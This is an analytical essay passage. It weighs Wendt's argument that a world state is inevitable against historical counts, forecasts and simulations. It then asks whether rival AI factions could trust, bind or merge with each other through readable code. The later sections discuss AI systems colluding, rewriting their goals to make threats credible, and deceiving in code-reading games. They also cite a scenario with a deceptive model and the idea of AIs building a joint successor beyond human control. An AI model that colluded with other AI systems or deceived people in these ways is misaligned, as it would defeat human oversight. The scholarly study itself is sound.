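Wendt could repair the argument by making it conditional: if states are enemies or rivals, they will compete in arms until the cost of war pushes them towards peace. This is consistent with the 1992 view and explains why the early stages might be unstable, but it explains the later stages much less well. States that have become friends have little reason to race each other for better weapons, so the pressure that brought them together should weaken just as they approach the final step. The weapons they already have would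 remain dangerous, and outsiders might acquire some, but neither danger would push friends together as constantly as an arms race pushes rivals.

At that point Wendt relies on the possibility that a friend will change its mind. In his 1995 reply to Mearsheimer, he had refused to give the mere possibility of attack that much importance. The two positions can be reconciled if the length of time matters, since an event too unlikely to worry about in one lifetime can become almost certain over many centuries.

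But if Wendt counts any lasting possibility of betrayal against collective security, he must also count any lasting possibility of civil war or capture against the world state.

The 1992 and 2003 claims are therefore compatible if the later one describes a tendency among distrustful states that want recognition and keep improving their weapons, but they conflict if anarchy, whatever states make of it, is supposed to guarantee a world state.

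## What history and simulations show about political consolidation

Nobody can yet check Wendt's forecast against the outcome, so he proposes three kinds of indirect evidence. Historians can ask whether political authority has gathered into ever larger units, and whether existing states formed as his theory describes. Modellers can simulate systems of states and see what they develop into. Wendt grants that none of this evidence could be decisive.

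### Carneiro's count

The best-known figure comes from the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who in 1978 estimated that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It has about 200 today.

Most of those communities were villages that left no written records, so any estimate of their number depends on guesses about the world's population and the size of a typical community. One standard estimate puts the population in 1000 BC at about 50 million. With 600,000 communities, the average would be about 80 people, which is plausible if most were villages and foraging bands. The Kuikuru village in Brazil where Carneiro began fieldwork in 1953 had about 145 people. If that size was typical, there were about 345,000 communities, but the difference between the two estimates hardly matters when the number later fell to 200.

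More importantly, Wendt dated the 600,000 communities to 1000 BC in his 2003 article but to 5,000 years ago in the Hiram talk. Carneiro, in his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, put the number at about half a million around 1500 BC and thought it had never been higher. The date in the talk is probably a slip, because the same population estimates give about 14 million people for 3000 BC, or only 23 per community.

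The mistake in the starting date would change a forecast considerably. If the number of independent political communities fell at a constant rate from 600,000 in 1000 BC to 200 in 2003, it halved every 260 years and would reach one around the year 4000. If the fall began 5,000 years ago, the number halved every 430 years and would reach one around 5300.

### Why villages became states

Carneiro attributes the decline to war over limited land. The Kuikuru of Brazil lived in a single self-governing village, even though they got more food from their land and labour than the Inca, who ruled some ten million people. This contradicted the common view among archaeologists when Carneiro went to Brazil, which was that a food surplus from farming let some people specialise in other work, and that states followed more or less automatically.

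Both Amazonia and Peru had frequent wars, so Carneiro looked at what defeated villages could do. In Amazonia, they could move and plant new fields elsewhere in the forest. In the river valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on both sides, they had nowhere to go and were forced to submit. Victorious villages grew into chiefdoms, and chiefdoms conquered one another until some became states. Carneiro found similar barriers around the Nile, the Valley of Mexico and Crete. He later added that dense neighbouring settlements can also trap a defeated village, though states take longer to form that way.

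Nobody can leave the Earth after losing a war, so Carneiro's theory gives a reason to expect consolidation on a global scale too. He called the trend towards a world state irresistible, but he also told an interviewer that societies "never voluntarily give up their sovereignty".

Carneiro's count is less useful to Wendt because Carneiro thinks conquest produced the decline, whereas Wendt expects the great powers to join a world state by consent. If nuclear weapons have ruled out conquest between great powers, the main process that reduced 600,000 communities to 200 can no longer produce a world state, and the past rate of decline is a poor guide to the future rate.

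Carneiro's examples also show how conquerors kept larger units together. In the sixteenth century, the rulers of Coosa, a chiefdom in what is now Georgia, left conquered chiefs in office. One of these chiefs stopped paying tribute, and Coosa's chief asked visiting Spaniards to help subdue him. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, replaced conquered chiefs with his own brothers and sons. He made his chiefdom more stable by tightening control, without giving his subjects equal standing.

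### Forecasts of a date

Several scholars have extended the trend to the point where only one state remains. In 1945, Hart graphed the record sizes of land empires, and Raoul Naroll and Louis Marano made forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1978, Carneiro projected a single state around 2300, which would require the number of states to fall about six times faster than its average rate since 1000 BC. By 2005 he was more cautious and said it would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands".

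In a simple count, Liechtenstein matters as much as China. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, avoids this by using an "effective number" of states, a measure that political scientists also apply to parties. If each state *i* holds a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of the world's land, the effective number is

*N* = 1 / Σ*s<sub>i</sub>*².

Four states with 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land have an effective number of 3, because the smallest hardly counts. Taagepera took most of his areas from historical atlases and treated the blank parts of the maps as many small communities. Between 5,000 years ago and the 1990s, the effective number by area fell from close to a million to 24. By population, it fell from about a thousand to 15. He fitted exponential curves to both series, and the curves reach one around the year 4000.

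His model predicts that the population figure will be roughly the square root of the area figure, because large states tend to include the most crowded land. This holds for an area figure of a million and a population figure of a thousand. For the current area figure of 24, the model predicts a population figure of about 5, but the actual figure is 15, so people are now spread over more states than predicted.

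Because of this gap, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, project a single state around the year 3700 by area but 5000 by population. The two dates cannot both be right, since a state that governed all the land would also govern all the people. They combine several measures to get 4600, and warn that "projections are not predictions". Another chapter of their book, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, extrapolates from the growth of the largest state's area and gives a date of about 4400.

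Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, fitted a quadratic curve to the level of political integration, using coded data on 289 archaeological cases from the past 12,000 years. They concluded that a world state will probably appear by the year 5000, though they acknowledged possible problems with the method.

| Forecast | Trend it extends | Single state by about |
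|---|---|---|
| Carneiro (1978) | Number of independent communities | 2300 |
| Taagepera | Effective number by area and population | 4000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number by area | 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number by population | 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Area of the largest state | 4400 |
| Peregrine and colleagues | Level of political integration | 5000 |

These dates span 2,700 years, and only Carneiro's is close to Wendt's guess of 100 to 200 years. If the effective number by area falls at a constant percentage rate from 24 in 1997 to one in the year 4000, it will still be about 17 in 2200.

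The curves also don't show whether the last step, to a single state, would happen. Wendt told the Hiram audience that anyone who rejects a world state must believe consolidation will stop, perhaps with two remaining states balancing each other forever, and he found this implausible. Waltz, however, thought a system with two great powers was the most stable kind. The one modern example, the Cold War, ended when the Soviet Union broke up, which increased the number of states.

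Taagepera also found that the median large state stayed above half its peak size for 130 years, and that this duration has not changed in 5,000 years. States have grown much larger without becoming more durable. This is a bigger problem for Wendt than the distant dates, because his argument requires the world state to be permanent.

### The reversal since 1945

By some measures, political power is less concentrated than it was a century ago. The British Empire held about 27% of the world's land outside Antarctica around 1920, and the Mongol Empire about 18% at its height. Russia, now the largest state, has about 13%. Around 1800, China's Qing dynasty ruled roughly a third of humanity, while India, now the most populous country, has less than a fifth. The United Nations has nearly four times as many members as in 1945, though none has joined since South Sudan in 2011.

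Wendt counts the new states as a step towards recognition. Eighty years of break-up may also be only a temporary reversal of a trend towards consolidation that has lasted for millennia. Taagepera found that states grew mainly in three spurts, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, with large fluctuations in between. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* suggests that states, like cities, may reach a maximum size that none can exceed until conditions change.

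But the break-up may also reflect a lasting change. European empires expanded when they had weapons and organisation that their subjects lacked, and shrank once those subjects could organise and arm themselves. If ruling unwilling people has become permanently harder, very large empires may not return. That would remove conquest as a route to a world state without making the peaceful route any easier.

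A count of legally independent states can miss other kinds of consolidation. In *Global State Formation in the 21st Century*, Shaw argues that the American-led "Western state conglomerate", together with the global institutions it largely dominates, is the beginning of a global state, though a highly contradictory one. The conglomerate does not meet Wendt's strict definition, because its members can still use force without one another's consent. It has also come under strain. In *Untied Nations?*, Chesterman (2025) mentions talk of the United States annexing Greenland, a territory of its NATO ally Denmark.

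### How earlier systems of states ended

Most of the neorealists' evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined eight earlier or non-European cases covering more than 2,000 years, including the Near East under the Assyrians, the Mediterranean under Rome, and ancient China. They concluded that the cases contradict any theory in which systems of states tend towards balance. States often failed to combine against a rising power because each hoped others would resist it for them, or because they were unsure where the main danger lay. The rising power could then dominate if it could administer what it conquered. New states entering the system from outside made domination harder.

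Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2009) replied to the article in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?*, so the question is not settled. But Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, which summarises a review of four books, also concludes that strong versions of the theory cannot be reconciled with the evidence. A weak version might be, but only if it separates the pressures Waltz described from his prediction that they produce a balance.

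These findings help Wendt's case against Waltz because they show that anarchy does not reliably preserve itself. New powers also cannot enter a global system from outside. But most of the systems that failed to balance came under a single dominant power. McKeil (2018), in *Abstracting the World Government Question*, distinguishes such concentration of power from real unification, in which the members come to share an identity and accept common government as legitimate. Wendt's forecast requires real unification, for which the historical examples are much weaker.

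China is the best example of a whole system coming under one state. It had well over a hundred states in the eighth century BC and seven major ones by the fourth. Qin conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui asks why Europe did not also come under one state, although it too had many states that fought, formed alliances and built up their armies.

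Hui's answer begins with Qin's reforms. From 356 BC its minister Shang Yang strengthened the central government's control over peasants, who supplied taxes and soldiers, and rewarded success in battle with higher rank. Qin also used bribes and separate deals to divide its opponents, who often attacked one another instead of uniting against it. European rulers relied more on mercenaries and loans, which gave them armies quickly but left their states too weak to keep conquering. Hui does not think either outcome was inevitable, since rulers in both places could have made choices that led to a different one.

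China's early imperial history only partly supports Wendt's view that empires fall because their subjects resist. Revolts brought down the Qin dynasty about fifteen years after it unified China, but they did not end imperial rule. The Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire and, with one interruption, ruled it for about four centuries.

Rome came closer to Wendt's idea of equal recognition. McKeil cites the gradual spread of Roman citizenship as evidence of limited unification, and in AD 212 the emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to almost all free inhabitants. The empire's western half still broke up in the fifth century. Foreign invasions contributed heavily to the breakup, and a world state would not face them. But Rome had also suffered repeated civil wars over who should be emperor, a question that equal citizenship did not settle.

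### States that joined by agreement

Wendt suggests that his theory should explain at least part of how existing states formed, but he does not examine any cases in detail. Europe seems a promising one. The historian Charles Tilly estimated that it had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. However, war and conquest caused much of this consolidation, and Europe has more than 40 states today.

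Some states have united by agreement, which Carneiro said never happens. Thirteen American states adopted a common constitution in the 1780s, Tanganyika and Zanzibar formed Tanzania in 1964, and East Germany joined West Germany in 1990. In *Federalism* (1964), the political scientist William Riker argued that politicians accept a federal union when they face a military threat from outside or want to prepare for one. If he is right, states can unite peacefully only while they have an outside rival, so the process would stop before it included the whole world.

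*Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* reviews a theory that competition between societies favours those whose members cooperate. Selfish people do better within a group, but cooperative groups defeat selfish ones. This could explain why societies have grown so large. It also raises a related difficulty for a world state, which would have no rivals and therefore no outside pressure to stay cohesive.

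### Computer models

History has happened only once, but researchers can simulate a system of states hundreds of times. Most models start with a map divided into small territories, each an independent state. In every round, a state may attack a neighbour it expects to defeat, other states may join in, and the winner takes land or resources.

Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll used a model of this kind, with about a hundred hexagonal territories, in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990). Systems in which states pursued power without restraint tended to lose most of their members, and many of these systems came under a single empire. In a 1994 article, they tested collective security by having states defend the victims of aggression, and found that this helped states survive. That result poses a problem for Wendt's prediction that collective security will give way to a world state.

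In *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), Lars-Erik Cederman, whose work Wendt recommends, simulated a world in which some states sought conquest and others only defended themselves. The simulation could end with one great power, two or several. One power was more likely to take over when defence was easier or when states could form defensive alliances, although both might be expected to protect small states. Under these conditions fewer rivals grew large, so the first aggressor to break through met less resistance. In his 2003 model, states could use less force far from their capitals, which limited their growth until better technology extended their reach.

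Newer models focus more on how states fall apart. Sergey Gavrilets, David Anderson and Peter Turchin built on Carneiro's theory in a 2010 model in which villages conquer one another but subordinate chiefs can secede. Large polities kept forming and quickly collapsing rather than settling into one state. They lasted longer when the richer side usually won conflicts and when there were accepted rules for succession.

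Geography also affects whether conquest leads to unification. In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and three colleagues simulated conquest on a detailed map of Eurasia. Under the same rules of war, China tended to unify while Europe stayed divided. Mountains and other obstacles were enough on their own to produce this difference. So was the location of good farmland, because northern China has a large productive core.

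A model simple enough to solve on paper shows why secession matters so much. Suppose that other states absorb each state at an average rate *a* per century, and that each state splits in two at a rate *b*. Let *r* = *b*/*a*, and suppose that it is less than 1. In the long run, the fraction of time that the world spends as a single state is

*r* / (−ln(1 − *r*)).

If states never split, the world unites once and stays united. If they split a fifth as often as others absorb them (*r* = 0.2), the world is united 90% of the time. That share falls to 72% when *r* is 0.5, to about 50% when *r* is 0.8, and towards zero as *r* approaches 1. These rates are invented, but the result shows that mergers can outnumber splits without producing a permanent world state. Models that end in a lasting empire usually make it hard or impossible for conquered territory to leave.

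None of these models tests Wendt's own contribution, the desire for recognition. He admits that Cederman's work does not address it. A modeller could add this desire by letting conquered people revolt more often when their rulers deny them equal standing, and by letting rulers choose whether to grant it. If large unions of equals then outlasted empires under a wide range of assumptions, Wendt's argument would have real support. So far, the simulations mainly show that war can concentrate power.

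### European integration since 2015

In the Hiram talk, Wendt also cited the recent trends of European integration and growing use of United Nations approval for military force. He expected the European Union to integrate further, even in security.

He was partly right about Europe. EU members agreed on a framework for joint defence projects in 2017 and set up a fund for defence research and development in 2021. In 2025 they created a programme of up to €150 billion in loans for military equipment. Bulgaria became the twenty-first country to adopt the euro in January 2026.

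But the loans go to national governments, which keep their own armies and decide for themselves whether to fight. Any member can still veto most major decisions on foreign and defence policy. The Union also lost one of its two strongest military powers when Britain left. Much of the new defence effort is a response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to doubts about American protection, so it fits Riker's theory of outside threats at least as well as it fits a widening sense of "we".

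### The Security Council and the use of force

Wendt called the UN's role in approving force an "embryo" of the authority a world state would need. His examples were the 1991 Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya, and he acknowledged Kosovo and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as exceptions.

Chesterman writes that the Security Council became much more active after it authorised force against Iraq in 1990. It could still act only when some state was willing to lead, because no government had ever placed troops under its command as the UN Charter envisaged. The 2011 intervention in Libya divided the Council's members, some of whom thought NATO had used a mandate to protect civilians as cover for overthrowing the government. The Council was unable to deal with the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and in 2024 Secretary-General António Guterres said that its inaction had "perhaps fatally" undermined its authority.

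The Security Council still authorises force. In autumn 2025 it approved a force to fight gangs in Haiti and another to help stabilise Gaza, with Russia and China abstaining both times. But in January 2026 the United States attacked Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, without the Council's approval. The five permanent members can still veto any resolution against themselves, so the Council has come no closer since 1990 to controlling the great powers, which Wendt's world state would have to do.

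Earlier hopes for global unity followed a similar course. In *Cosmopolitan Imaginaries and International Disorder*, McKeil (2025) studies the waves of enthusiasm that followed the two world wars and the Cold War. Each project for global unity claimed to speak for all humankind, but some groups did not feel included, and governments used national identities to reassert their power. Wendt argues that the struggle for recognition pushes people towards a common state, but in McKeil's cases it repeatedly helped to break up these projects.

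## Whether AI factions that can read each other's code could trust each other

States have seldom united by agreement, partly because they cannot see each other's intentions or bind themselves to keep promises. AI factions in conflict, meaning AI systems or groups of copies that each pursue their own goals, might find it easier to agree because they consist of software that others could in principle read. Whether they could trust each other depends on what stops states from agreeing.

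### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

War harms both sides, so both would be better off reaching the same result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments sometimes fail to find a deal that avoids war.

Suppose that states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost them *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between

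*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

If each has an even chance of winning and war costs each of them 0.1, A's share can be anything from 40% to 60%.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why states may miss this range. One is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated a fifty-fifty chance if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and revealing its war plans would have made winning harder.

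The other reason is the commitment problem, in which states fail to reach a deal they would both prefer because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Axelrod's strategy of copying the other player's last move does not help them, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

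A large advantage from striking first can put states in this position. Suppose, in the example above, a state wins 70% of the time if it attacks first and 30% if its rival does. A surprise attack is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so each state needs at least 60% of the territory to stay peaceful, and no division can give them both that much. If they could commit to not striking first, both would again accept any division between 40% and 60%.

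Shifts in power cause a similar problem. A rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will have good reason to demand more once it is strong, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him to stop there, and Fearon suggests that this may have contributed to a war neither side wanted.

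### What readable code would change

Copeland's objection to Wendt was that states cannot be sure of each other's present and future motives. Fearon's commitment problem arises even if both sides know each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, so reading a rival's goals would not be enough to solve it. A faction would have to show that its code contains a rule about its future conduct, and that it could not drop the rule even when breaking it would be to its advantage.

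*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how an AI might bind itself to keep a promise. The AI promises to reward a person named Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it gains nothing by rewarding her, so she has no reason to believe the promise. The AI could solve this by changing its own goals so that it strongly prefers to keep its word, but only if Alice can at least partly observe the change.

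The same method would make threats credible, so it could also help one faction extort concessions from another. Miller and colleagues add that an AI able to rewrite its goals has less to lose from a bad reputation, because it can break a promise and then rewrite itself to regain trust. Others would therefore have less reason to rely on its past behaviour.

Readable code would make it harder to bluff about resolve. It would reveal less about strength, much of which lies in weapons, factories and data centres. A faction would also have the same reason as Japan to hide its military plans. Cryptographers can prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, which might let a faction prove that it would keep one promise while keeping the rest of its code secret. Such proofs still require a lot of computation for large AI systems.

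### Cooperating only with a copy

Game theorists have studied readable code mainly through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs might be as follows, with the first player's payoff given first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
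| **First player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the stag hunt, a state that is sure its neighbour will cooperate wants to cooperate too. In this game, each player gains one point by defecting, whatever the other does. Two rational players therefore both defect and get 0 each, although they would each have got 2 if both had cooperated.

The computer scientist Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game so that each player submits a computer program that makes the choice. Because a program is also a file, one program can read another. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by Howard.

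Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players meet only once, so their cooperation does not depend on a later chance to retaliate.

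This equilibrium is fragile because it depends on the exact text. If the two programs differed by a single space, both would defect. Rival factions would be unlikely to write identical programs by chance, so they would have to agree on a text first.

### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues removed the need for identical code. Their best-known program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit it, because it cannot find a proof that a defector will cooperate.

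It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each will cooperate only after proving that the other will, which seems to leave both waiting. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gives the answer. If a proof system can prove that "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The reasoning for two FairBots is as follows:

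1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If this statement has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so the statement will be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both programs cooperate.
5. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

A real program cannot search for proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length. This version still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

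A program's default when it finds no proof also matters. Duclaux and colleagues matched this cautious program, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, with a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof about the two programs gives another valid proof of the same length, so they always make opposite choices. No opponent can exploit the cautious program, so it must be the one that defects. The trusting program gets −1, although each would have cooperated with many other programs.

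Programs can simulate each other instead of looking for proofs. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that probability is 1%, a program that always defects earns only 0.03 on average against Oesterheld's, while one that always cooperates earns 2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this approach more generally in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* and consider it more robust than comparing programs' texts, because it treats programs that behave alike in the same way.

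### Fair and unfair bargains

Mutual cooperation is only one of many program equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that players can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs in which each gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is 0.

Suppose both players submit the same program, which has the first player cooperate 40% of the time and the second always cooperate, but defects if the other player submits a different program. The first player then gets 2.6 on average and the second gets 0.2. This is a bad deal for the second player, but they would get at most 0 by switching programs, so it is also an equilibrium.

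Factions that could trust each other completely would therefore still have to bargain over terms. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that interacting AI systems can usually settle into any of several stable arrangements, some much better than others, and that greater capability does not by itself lead them to a good one. Each faction might rush to commit to a program that demands most of the gains and punishes refusal. If two factions did this at the same time, both programs would carry out their punishments.

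Wendt expects unequal arrangements to fail because the subordinate party eventually resists. A faction that had written its acceptance of bad terms into its own code might be unable to resist, even if it later regretted the agreement.

### Experiments with language models

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this field. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They first showed models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

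The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive names and comments, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better, but 88% is not very reassuring when a mistake could be fatal. In the stag hunt, an indifferent state needed to be 90% sure of its neighbour if cooperating alone meant conquest.

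In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can gain a point by taking a coin that makes the other player lose two. Each of ten runs had ten rounds, and after every round the models could see the opposing program and rewrite their own. Some models were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

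The deceptive players did not score much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest players and populations of deceptive players were both stable. In the Coin Game, the players that simply maximised their score took over.

These results are weaker evidence about trust through code than they first seem. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first round and then relied increasingly on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple strategies that returned good or bad treatment in kind. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from repeated play, which factions could not rely on if one surprise attack might destroy them.

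Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini write and improve a program in response to its partner's code. In three simple games, the programs reached the best joint result almost immediately. One of these games gave each player 11 for the best combination of moves but took away 30 for some mismatches. In a harder task, two agents had to cross a grid and collect food together, and their results varied widely and got worse in later rounds. The partners had no reason to cheat in any of these tasks, so the experiment tested coordination rather than trust between rivals.

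### How much the parties must see

Real factions might see only part of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues studied this situation with eight simple programs. When the programs could read each other completely, the prisoner's dilemma had three kinds of equilibrium: one with full cooperation, one with none, and one in which both players cooperated 61% of the time. They also simulated populations in which successful programs spread, and every population ended in full cooperation.

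They then gave each program only a partial signal about which of the eight it faced. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing a program it would cooperate with. When the required likelihood was 80%, a signal that removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity produced no cooperation, while one that removed 48% led every simulated population to cooperate fully. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate.

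The exact threshold depends on the programs and on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. If Duclaux and colleagues assumed the wrong answer, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. If real factions behaved similarly, years of growing openness might have no effect until trust appeared suddenly, and a small loss of openness could end it. Factions that feared destruction would also need more certainty than those with less at stake.

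### Reading a neural network

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Lin and colleagues give two reasons why one network cannot usefully read another's weights. First, each network would have to be large enough to take in the other. Second, the weights describe behaviour poorly, because rearranging a network's internal units changes the order of the numbers without changing what the network does.

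Researchers can study a network's internal activity, but they cannot yet turn it into a program that anyone could check line by line. Duclaux and colleagues expect this research to help one agent reason about another's behaviour, but they say much work remains to get from their small programs to large neural networks. A rival faction would need very reliable tools, since its survival might depend on them.

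Comparing two networks is much easier than understanding them. Two copies of a model can check that their weights are identical, so Tennenholtz's original program could work for them. They would also have to compare their instructions and memories, because identical networks can behave differently given different information. These checks could help copies within a faction trust one another, but they would not help rival factions with different weights.

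Rival factions could instead hand particular decisions to ordinary software. For example, each might give a short program sole control over its missiles and let the other inspect the program. AI makes this more practical because it can now write very large proofs that a computer can check. Duclaux and colleagues produced about 159,000 lines of definitions and proofs in roughly two months, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of them. The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. A faction could therefore accept a proof from its worst enemy, provided it understood the statement being proved and trusted the checker.

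Supplying a proof would also remove the need for programs like FairBot to search through every possible proof up to a given length, which would take far too long in practice. Checking a supplied proof is much faster. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs would do without running the searches.

But a proof about the missile program would cover only the missiles that program controls. The faction could still build others, attack by different means or persuade someone else to attack. To rule this out, its rival would need a proof about the network that makes the faction's plans. Nobody knows how to express "this network will never betray an agreement" as a precise statement about the network's weights, let alone prove it.

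### Proving which code is running

Even a perfect proof is worthless if a faction shows one program and runs another. Duclaux and colleagues proved more generally that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means that both players defect.

Some computer chips can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded. A faction that relied on such a record would have to trust the chip's maker and would learn nothing about computers its rival had hidden. Testing the program from outside would reveal only how it behaves in the situations tested. Factions would probably need inspectors in each other's data centres and a way to detect secret ones. States have faced similar problems in verifying arms control treaties.

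The inspections would have to continue as long as the agreement lasted, because a faction could replace its software after the inspectors left. The factions could try to make the software impossible to change, but then they could not correct its mistakes or adapt it to new circumstances. If they allowed changes only with both sides' consent, each could block a repair that the other needed.

They could also put the most important computers under a joint body that could stop unauthorised changes. That would solve much of the commitment problem, but the body would need enough force to act against either faction, and both would have to trust whoever controlled it. Without such a body, each faction would have reason to keep weapons in reserve in case the other changed its code, as states arm themselves because a friendly government may not last.

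## Whether AI factions would merge instead of balancing

AI factions that could not keep checking each other's code indefinitely might merge instead, so that no rival remained to break the agreement. They could in principle merge more completely than states can, by giving up their separate goals altogether. When two countries unite, both peoples keep their own loyalties and may separate again, as the Czechs and Slovaks did in 1993.

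### Copies, averages, successors and shared goals

AI companies already run many copies of one model at once, and two copies can work for opposing owners. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, a company isolates several versions of a deceptive model and asks each the same questions. They all give the same simple excuse, but their answers contradict one another when the questions become detailed. Copies might also compete if each sought resources for itself rather than for a common purpose.

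Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they count any number of copies as one AI if all work toward the same end. By that standard, there could be very few factions. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest models, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

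Averaging the weights of two models combines them more literally. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed in *Model soups* (2022) that this can improve accuracy when both models started from the same trained network. It generally fails for networks that developers trained separately, because units that do the same thing can be in different positions. For example, a network with two internal units can return any number it receives. One unit passes on positive inputs, the other passes on the size of negative inputs, and the output is the first minus the second. Swapping the units doesn't change what the network does, but averaging the original and swapped versions makes every weight zero, so the result returns zero for every input. Even when averaging works, nobody can tell in advance whether the new model's goals will be a fair compromise.

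A joint successor avoids this problem because the parties choose its goals. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each will hide information from the other. Merging avoids some of these difficulties, but the merged company's managers may pursue their own interests. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid both sets of problems by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and property. They would have to inspect it only once, while building it, which he thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

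Alternatively, the AIs could stay separate and each rewrite itself to pursue the combined goal. Dai thought this would work as well as a merger if a trusted third party could verify the changes. He added that the process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

Another arrangement resembles a merger, but the rivals continue to exist. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario that varies the assumptions of *AI 2027*, three AIs build a fourth to enforce a division of resources among the three. The post compares this enforcer to a government.

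| Arrangement | What remains afterwards | Does it end the rivalry? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Many instances, perhaps with different owners | Only if they share a purpose |
| Averaged weights | One network with unpredictable goals | Perhaps between close relatives, but on unknown terms |
| Joint successor | One agent with agreed goals and all the property | Yes, if the originals really shut down |
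| Combined goal | Several agents that want the same thing | Yes, if none can secretly change back |
| Joint enforcer | Separate rivals under a common authority | No, but it can stop them from fighting |

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

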